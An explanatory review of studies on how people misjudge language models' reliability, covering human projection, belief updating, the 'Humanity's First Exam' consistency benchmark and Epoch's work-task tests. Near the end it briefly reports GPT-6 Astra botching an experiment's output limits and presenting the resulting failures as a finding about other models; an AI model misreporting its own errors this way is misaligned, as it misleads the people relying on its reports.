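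For each question, the score is *b* if the model is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, which gives a result between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident in the model earns 0.8 of a possible 1 when it is right, and 0.2α of a possible α when it is wrong. When α is 99, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones.

The table shows five of the eight models. The figures in brackets are billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.

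| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%, where the small and much weaker Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. Larger models answer more questions correctly, but people who have seen them do well expect too much of them, and when mistakes have serious consequences, this overconfidence outweighs the models' greater ability.

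### How much GPT-4's last place proves

The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and the paper gives no error bars. Each score comes from 500 random pairs of questions, and at this threshold almost all the weight falls on the pairs where the model was wrong. If a model missed 125 of the 500 and beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling error alone would be about 0.009 for that model. GPT-4 leads Alpaca by 0.103 in the 50% column, so that result is more reliable.

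No one in the survey stated a belief about GPT-4, so the researchers used a fitted model of people's beliefs. They checked whether GPT-4 had answered the first question in a pair correctly, used BERT to estimate how likely a person was to react, and adjusted the belief by the average amounts participants had reported after right and wrong answers. This is a reasonable way to avoid running eight surveys. But a real user of GPT-4 has seen many answers and knows something of its reputation, while these simulated users had seen one answer from an unnamed model.

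A more serious difficulty is that the score would produce such a reversal even if every user's beliefs were as accurate as possible. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions and another on 40%, and their mistakes follow no pattern. The best any user can do is to assign the first model an 80% chance of being right on every question, and the second a 40% chance. At the 50% threshold, the better model scores 0.68 and the weaker one 0.52. At the 99% threshold, they score 0.22 and 0.60. This happens because the score at 99% depends almost entirely on how confident users are about the questions a model misses, and users who are rightly confident in the better model overall are also confident about those questions. GPT-4's fall from first place to last is therefore weak evidence that people over-trusted it.

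The score also differs from performance in use, the second of the two formulas, because it averages over random questions, whereas *h*(*x*|*f*) covers only those that people would choose to ask. The 99% column implies that the simulated users gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions each model missed. Someone who insists on 99% confidence would not rely on either model at those odds. A direct test would have let people choose questions for each model and then counted the errors.

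Vafa and colleagues repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. GPT-4 again came last at 99%, but it came first of the eight at 95%. The repeat used the same fitted beliefs and weighting of errors, so it has most of the original's weaknesses.

### Judging people and judging models

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence that people generalize badly about language models. Language models and 15 people answered high school chemistry questions and a type of logic puzzle. Other participants saw one answer and predicted whether the same person or model would get a second question right. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which.

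Participants' confident predictions, whether of a right or a wrong answer, came true more often for people than for models. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy for people's answers, but the relationship was less clear for models'. Unlike the weighted score, this comparison sets beliefs directly against results, but it covers only 585 pairs of questions from two subjects. MIT's news article about the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), reports the finding without mentioning these limits. In the article, Ashesh Rambachan, one of the study's three authors, explains that people judge models the way they judge other people, which fails because models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

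Two of the authors pursued this explanation the following year in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the fact that a short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept, because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the error. The paper uses "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that only a person who understood the concept would answer correctly. A keystone is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

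Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether an example fitted the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then supplied a word that did not rhyme. If a person had given that explanation, a reader would have had good reason to expect the rhyme.

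These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the eight in the original study are older. Their successors make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so the rates are out of date. Current models answer most of the MMLU questions correctly, so a repeat of the survey would need harder or more unusual questions to test whether people can predict the remaining errors.

### What people learn from more than one answer

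Rambachan told MIT that people may get better at judging language models by using them. Later studies have looked at this kind of experience rather than repeating the original survey. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task in random order. In every round they decided whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

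After each answer, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The researchers calculated the correct revision from what each participant had said beforehand about how one right or wrong answer would affect them. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every ten points of extra confidence at the end of one task, people started the next about three points more confident. The more accurate people thought the assistant was, the more readily they let it answer, so a good run with pictures could lead someone to accept bad advice about grammar.

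Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. The participants did not know that a script fixed the accuracy of each task separately, and a system that does one job well may well be better at others. The experiment does show that people still misjudge the system's accuracy by some margin after seeing ten answers with immediate feedback.

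People may also expect too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a correct diagram. The rules made it best to bid what that chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

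If the tool had kept working at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20, and the people who had seen the best tool undervalued it most. Bidding less than the tool was worth may be partly reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions and could not be sure of doing it well. A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and described by UC Irvine (2025) points toward over-trust. People generally overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and wording that expressed uncertainty helped them judge better.

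*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) suggests that improving a model may not close the gap between its average quality and the quality users encounter. In this economic analysis, users know a model's average quality but not its quality on the task in front of them. Gans compares the model to a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 meters and dangerous ones of 8. An inspector who averages the spans gets 5 meters. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. Twice as many supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The averages differ because the inspector gives every span equal weight. A benchmark whose questions matched the user's own would not have this gap.

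A user who knows where a system is reliable can use it for those questions and avoid it for the rest. In Gans's model, this knowledge is most valuable when the system is too unreliable to use blindly, and becomes less valuable once the system is good enough to use without checking. How good that is depends on the stakes. Someone drafting emails may not need this knowledge if the system is right 97% of the time, but a user who requires 99% accuracy still has to know which questions make up the other 3%.

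## Maths problems and a parenting chatbot: judging AI by what people find hard

In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, one participant thought less of a model because it had struggled with a question that people find easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the habit of expecting an AI system to find difficult what people find difficult. They modelled this habit mathematically and tested it in three experiments, two with school maths problems and one with a parenting chatbot. It led people to trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

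### The ability model

When we judge how good someone is at mathematics, we tend to assume that each person has a single level of ability, that more able people do better on every problem, and that harder problems lower everyone's chances. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the ability model. It also assumes that solving a harder problem is stronger evidence of high ability, and that failing an easier one is stronger evidence of low ability. Designers of standardized exams make similar assumptions when they estimate what a pupil can do.

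Suppose an agent is either able or weak, and an observer considers the two equally likely. An able agent passes a hard item with probability 0.6 and an easy one with probability 0.95. For a weak agent, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief that the agent is able after seeing one result should be the chance that an able agent would produce that result, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that a weak agent would. After a success on a hard item, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.

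| Result | Chance if the agent is able | Chance if the agent is weak | New belief that the agent is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard item | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| Success on an easy item | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% |
| Failure on a hard item | 0.40 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Failure on an easy item | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14% |

Seeing an agent succeed at an easy item barely changes the observer's mind, since weak agents usually succeed too, but seeing it fail changes the observer's mind a great deal, because able agents almost never fail easy items.

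To reason this way about an AI system, the observer has to know which items are hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people use a mixture:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for AI).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 1, the observer judges entirely by what people find hard. If people start from human difficulty as a first guess and then correct it with what they know about the system, λ = *s*²/(*s*² + *h*²), where *s* is the amount of error in what they know and *h* is how far they think difficulty for AI might differ from difficulty for people. Someone who knows little about AI has a large *s*, so their λ is close to 1. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore decline to call projection a bias, since it may be a reasonable starting point for a user with almost no information.

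### When the system does not share our difficulties

The reasoning in the table fails if the items people find hard are no harder for the system. Suppose the system is either good, getting 90% of all items right, or poor, getting 60% right, and the starting belief that it is good is 50%. One success should then raise that belief to 60%, and one failure should lower it to 20%, however hard people find the item.

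After seeing the system pass a hard item, an observer who relies on the ability model expects it to pass an easy item 91% of the time, when the correct figure is 78%. After seeing it fail an easy item, the same observer expects it to pass a hard item only 17% of the time, when the correct figure is 66%. The failure widened this second gap, but most of it was there from the start, because the ability model gave the system only a 35% chance on hard items before the observer had seen any results.

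### 414 school math problems

For their experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They had adults solve the problems online and defined each problem's human difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. The adults were right 67% of the time on average, while the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 was right 82% of the time. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest tenth, where people scored about 95%.

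Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had done. They tried each problem themselves, which gave them a sense of how hard it was, and earned more for accurate predictions. Their predictions for ChatGPT averaged 80%, very close to its real score, but ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. People over-trusted ChatGPT on easy problems and under-trusted it on hard ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

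The participants' predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in people's success from problem to problem, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because a single pass or fail is harder to predict than an average. The human figure for each problem averages about 40 people, while ChatGPT made only one attempt at each.

The researchers also showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and let them revise a prediction about a different problem. As the ability model implies, successes on hard problems raised predictions more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. The study estimated that a success on one of the hardest problems raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference between the easiest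 and hardest problems was only about 5 points.

How wrong the predictions were depended on the system. For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, participants expected ChatGPT's success rate to fall by about three percentage points. It fell by about one, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its success rate fell by about three points. Applied to Bard, the same predictions would have been too high, but they would have been right about how much lower its success rate was on problems people found harder.

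### Where human difficulty is a good guide

Projection does harm only where human difficulty is a poor guide to the system's performance, and how good a guide it is depends on the kind of task. It works well for software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared models' success with the time people took on the same tasks, and the logarithm of that time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 language tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relationship. For GPT-5 alone, the correlation was 0.47.

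What people find hard is a poor guide to how well AI grades children's writing. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers. Hardy found no detectable relationship between how hard a question was for human experts to score and how well the models scored it. Some of the easiest questions for people were the hardest for the models. However, the studies all used the same ten questions, so Hardy could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

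AI systems sometimes fail for reasons that users wouldn't think of. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, language models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry of its own, while people did about equally well either way. A quiz player who finds such a question easy has no reason to suspect that a model will miss it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5, but they still fail some items that people find easy.

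### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux show why projection can keep people from noticing where a system is weak, even after they have used it for months and seen many results. In their model, a manager has easy and hard tasks and decides whether people or an AI system will do each kind. The manager knows how able people are, judges difficulty entirely by human standards, and sees the system's results only on the tasks it is given.

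Suppose the manager gives the system only the hard tasks. If it does them better than people, the manager concludes that it has more ability. Under the ability model, an agent with more ability is at least as good at everything, so the manager gives it the easy tasks too. If it does the hard tasks worse than people, the manager concludes that it has less ability and stops using it. Either way, the manager stops dividing the work between the system and people, even if the system is better at one kind of task and worse at the other.

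Using the system for nothing, by contrast, can last indefinitely, because a manager who never tries it never sees evidence against a low opinion of it. Using it for everything can also last, even when people would do the easy tasks better. The manager then sees results on both easy and hard tasks but explains them with a single level of ability, so good results on hard tasks can offset poor ones on easy tasks. Economists call each of these stable situations a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the manager's choice is the best one given their belief, and that belief fits the results as well as their mistaken model allows. If the system gradually improves, such a manager adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

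This assumes that the manager never doubts that ability is a single quantity. Real people may be nearly as reluctant to give up this belief. In experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Sixty decisions about Morgan or a black box

To test the prediction, Dreyfuss and Raux put together an easy set and a hard set of math problems. People were right on 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set. The researchers picked the problems so that ChatGPT was right on 66% of each set, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard problems. Participants made 60 decisions, 30 for each set. Each time, they chose a person or the AI to solve a problem, then learned whether the answer was right. A colored border showed which set the problem came from. At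 the end, participants decided whether a person or the AI would solve ten more problems from each set.

The researchers assumed that people would project less onto a system that seemed less human. For 59 participants, the AI was named Morgan, had a human-like logo, and gave a sample answer that appeared as if someone were typing it. The other 58 read a neutral description of a "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the first group assigned every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the second. The best choice, AI for the hard problems and people for the easy ones, was the most popular in both groups, chosen by 55% of the first and 73% of the second.

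Most people in both groups therefore kept dividing the work, whereas a manager who projected fully would have stopped. Giving the AI everything was a small mistake. Over the final 20 problems, the AI alone would get 13.2 right on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. The mistake was also hard to notice, because if a participant gave the AI half of the 30 easy problems, there was about a one in four chance that it would, by luck, do at least as well on them as people.

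The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so luck does not explain the difference between them. Participants expected less of the black box from the start, but the difference was still about 20 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for this. The difference had also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, but there the neutral description did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of those participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people. They repeated the experiment with the sets labelled as grade school and high school level, and the figures above come from that second run. The evidence that a less human presentation improves decisions therefore comes from only 117 people, who also saw a clear label on every problem.

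### The chatbot that confused car seats with baby food

The third experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, from ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and child-rearing that the economist Emily Oster founded. Dewey has a stock of questions with answers that the site's staff have checked. It uses a numerical measure of text similarity to find the stored question closest to the user's, then displays the answer. When Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

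Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations with the parenting chatbot Dewey for pairs of users who had asked the same question in different words and had both received useless answers. Two users asked which car seat was best to buy. One got the answer that the back seat was the safest place to install it, and the other got advice on choosing a brand of baby food. Two others asked whether they could eat chicken salad while pregnant. One got advice about leafy greens, and the other about chicken liver.

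Parents rated how useful the answers were. Other parents estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. Their median estimate was 13% for the answer about the back seat and 0.5% for the one about baby food.

The main experiment involved 905 Americans who had children, were expecting a child or hoped to conceive. They read three conversations in which Dewey had been useful, then two in which it had been useless. Half, chosen at random, saw the more reasonable error from each pair, and the rest saw the odder one. Both groups lost confidence in Dewey's accuracy, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the odd errors. Everyone then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the odd errors, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the odd-error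 group and 3.3% of the other group asked Dewey a question, which is only about 6 people and 15 people.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them must have been wrong about it. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the odd errors misled people, since parents found the large majority of Dewey's answers very useful. If a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, we would suspect that they weren't listening and expect more answers like it. Dewey gave this answer because its measure of similarity differs from ours, so the error is much weaker evidence of how it will handle the next question. On this reading, the people who turned away from Dewey under-trusted it for the same reason that others over-trusted ChatGPT on easy math problems.

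The odder answers may also have been slightly less useful. In all five pairs, raters scored the odder answer lower on average. The largest difference was in the chicken salad pair, at 2.12 against 2.69 on a five-point scale. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the effect on people's choices remained after the researchers adjusted for usefulness, but only about 26 people had rated each answer.

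How easily users can spot an error also matters, not just how much it reduces their trust. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food can see at once that it is useless, but a more reasonable-looking error is easier to accept. In an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that developers could account for how much each kind of mistake damages trust when they train a model. If this only made the remaining mistakes look more reasonable, users would trust the chatbot more and notice fewer of its errors.

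### How much oddness adds to an error

Any error lowers people's opinion of a system, and an odd one lowers it further. Müller (2025) measured both effects in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. In the first of three experiments, 33 people rated a simulated system that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it an average of 95 when it found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view.

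Danger had a larger effect than oddness. When the system missed someone who was hard to see, ratings averaged 82 if the person was far away and clear of the tracks, but 36 if they were on the tracks just ahead of the train. Participants rated the system lower for missing the people a train driver would worry about most, even though Müller had told them that it could not assess danger and only had to detect people.

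The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues found weaker evidence that people penalise odd errors. The researchers predicted that people would bid less for the tool after seeing it fail on simple diagrams than on complicated ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect of about three cents, which is how much two additional failures lowered bids.

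Two other results do suggest some projection. In questionnaires before and after the task, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on complicated diagrams did. And among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complicated ones, a difference that didn't appear among people who follow AI frequently. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

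### Matching expectations and being easy to see

To explain why the effect was so weak, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of the boundary between what a system can and can't do. Alignment is how well the boundary matches what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can't hold a conversation. Everyone expects this, so people use it without hesitation. Users can still become certain of where an unexpected boundary lies, through long experience or because the pattern of errors is obvious.

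The pattern was fairly obvious in the diagram experiment because participants saw the diagrams roughly from simplest to most complicated, or the reverse, and then read a summary of the results. Anyone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complicated ones, which might leave their average bid unchanged. Participants in the delegation task had similar help from colored borders, and most of them divided the work correctly. Dewey's readers had no such help. They could tell from two strange answers that Dewey could misunderstand a plain question, but not which questions it would misunderstand.

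Anthis and colleagues arrived at this explanation after seeing their results, and their experiment did not vary clarity. They propose another experiment in which the tool fails either at random or because of something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect that a boundary people cannot identify would put them off more than one in an unexpected place.

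## Easy questions that the models of 2026 still miss

The version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested in 2023 failed about a fifth of the school math problems that people find easiest. AI models have since reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a programming contest and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their abilities are still uneven, but failures on easy questions now take more effort to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether 18 models could correctly answer 544 questions every time, using questions that most people can answer without special knowledge.

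### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with popular social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams, for a total of 500 trial prompts. They sorted these into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or doing simple sums. Then they wrote new questions for each skill, so that no model could have seen them in training.

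A new question had to depend on a single skill, and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to meet the paper's "virality criteria": the question and the mistake had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve it with common sense or by looking, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. 321 questions qualified as "seeds".

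The finished test covers 20 of the skills and has 136 families of four prompts. Each family consists of a seed and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One published prompt has a picture of some coffee mugs, and the question is how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another has a picture of a neon sign, and the task is to list the color of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). Models from several companies got these wrong.

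### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. This figure does not distinguish a model that always gets the same 3% of questions wrong from one that gets every question wrong 3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues therefore use several measures:

| Measure | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | A right answer on a single try at a prompt |
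| pass@4 | At least one right answer in four tries at a prompt |
| pass⁴ | Four right answers in four tries at a prompt |
| family pass@4 | Solving a family at least once |
| family pass⁴ | Sixteen right answers, from four tries at each of a family's four prompts |

The 4 in pass⁴ is an exponent because a model with probability *p* of being right on each of four independent tries has probability *p*⁴ of getting all four right. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

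The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and solved every family at least once, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass⁴. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, was fifth on family pass⁴ with 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model solved nearly every family at least once but solved only 18.6% of them every time.

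People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but Faisal reports that their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, below the best models' single-try scores. There is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%, because getting one would require the same person to answer a whole family of questions repeatedly. Someone who erred at random on 9.2% of answers would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time. The models rarely miss any questions, so the odd thing about them is which ones they miss.

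### Scattered and concentrated errors

Family pass⁴ requires sixteen right answers, which a model that is right 97% of the time would give with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, if its errors were independent. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are strongly concentrated. The model gets 2.2% of answers wrong, an average of 0.35 mistakes per family of sixteen answers. If those mistakes were scattered at random, it would fail 30% of families, usually because of a single wrong answer. It actually failed 7.6% of families. Those families contain all its mistakes, so each has between four and five wrong answers on average.

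Even in these families, the model answers most questions correctly, so a user who tries one will probably see it succeed and may conclude that it can handle that kind of question. Trying several slight variations of the question would be more informative. A model that gets 29% of such questions wrong has a 71% chance of answering one correctly but only a 25% chance of answering all four correctly in four trials, if the trials are independent.

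Concentration also affects how much harm errors do in longer jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, a model fails most tasks of 23 or more steps if the steps are unrelated and one wrong step ruins the whole task. Concentrated errors reduce these failures when all the steps are alike, but not when the steps vary, because each new step may be of a kind the model finds hard. Sixteen answers within one family are all correct 85.8% of the time, compared with 61% for sixteen steps from families chosen at random. Someone who uses a model for one repetitive job will therefore find it either almost perfect or noticeably unreliable, while someone with varied work will see errors at close to the average rate.

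### Looking at pictures

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects.

Part of the reason is that most of the prompts, 316 of 544 (58%), include images. These prompts would produce more than half of the errors even if they were no harder than the text prompts. They account for 73% of the errors, so their error rate must be about twice that of the text prompts, a smaller difference than the 73% might suggest.

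Many current models can spend more time reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues found that this extra reasoning helped much less with visual mistakes than with mistakes involving text and symbols. This is probably because a model can reread a sentence or check a sum, but if it misreads an image at the outset, it reasons from a false description. A "thinking" setting therefore offers users less protection against errors with photographs and diagrams than with written problems, and users can't tell this from the setting itself.

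People can at least describe this weakness. Researchers use the term "failure region" for a describable set of inputs on which a system errs much more often than its average score suggests. "Questions about where things are in a picture" is too broad to be a good failure region, since the best models usually get such questions right. A narrower description might single out the families of questions that models often miss, but Google has published only 112 of the test's prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers cannot train models on them.

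### Questions chosen because models had failed them

None of these scores estimates how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. Every seed question is in the test because some model had already missed it, so the test omits the many easy questions that models always answer correctly. Calculating an everyday error rate would require knowing what share of the easy questions people ask resemble those in the test, which the test does not measure.

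Requiring only one mistake is also a weak filter. With five models and four tries each, a question had twenty chances to produce one. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would still have had a 46% chance of qualifying. Some seeds may therefore be questions that every model usually gets right, while others expose a lasting weakness. This mix could be one reason the scores are concentrated.

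The choice of models for the filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the filter would have selected more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong, which would favor OpenAI's. The size of the test also limits the ranking's precision. The prompts in a family tend to succeed or fail together, so Kelly and colleagues calculated their error bars from 136 families rather than 544 separate prompts. By the ordinary formula, a score of 92.4% on 136 families has a margin of error of four to five points either way.

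The criterion that a mistake should seem absurd also selects questions on which human projection leads people to over-trust a model. Such questions still exist for every model tested, including the best.

### Weaknesses that have disappeared

Two years ago, trick questions about everyday situations were easy for people and hard for models. SimpleBench, a benchmark of such questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social cues, with six options each. A model's score is its average over five runs.

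OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, about half the human figure. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%. A version of Anthropic's Claude Fable then reached 81.9%, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The benchmark's website was subtitled "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". Its makers have since crossed out "Still Surpasses" and the sentence saying that people outperform every model.

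The human baseline is too rough to show that models are now better than people at these questions. Nine participants answered 25 questions each, so the margin of error is at least five points. But the 42-point gap has closed. The score is a weaker measure of consistency, because an average over five runs can hide that a model got the same question right on some runs and wrong on others.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, while ordinary people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Models have since overtaken people, although the test's leaderboard lists a human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains that this figure means at least two people solved at least part of every task, not that anyone solved them all. A reader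 who took it for an average would think people were still well ahead.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. Google expects this to happen to its own test. To update it, Google is running a public competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still miss.

A user's mental list of a chatbot's weak points can also go out of date. Someone who learned in 2024 that chatbots fall for trick questions, and has avoided asking them any since, now trusts them too little on such questions. That user is unlikely to find out, because they no longer see how the model answers them. New weaknesses can also go unnoticed, especially when they are harder to describe than the old ones.

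Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's jaggedness no longer consists of simple errors and therefore takes more work to describe. Mollick had the model recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research would have taken a person months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless website full of tests, and after a complaint, the model turned it into a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also confidently explained poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had caught none of them on its own.

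Mollick's description fits this kind of work better than it fits pictures. In Google's test two weeks later, the same model got every answer right in only about three-quarters of the families of elementary questions. Users of Fable 5.2 have to watch for both sorts of failure. Anyone can catch a miscount of coffee mugs by looking at the picture, but noticing that a reading of a poem ignores the poet's own views takes some knowledge of poetry.

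### Level on the index and 17 points apart at work

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single number. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the comparison met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

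The method dates from an earlier round in October, when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%, but the researchers stress that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

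A benchmark score can miss failures like one in October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A coding benchmark would have tested whether the program ran, which it did. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Yet Epoch had to drop a simpler chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

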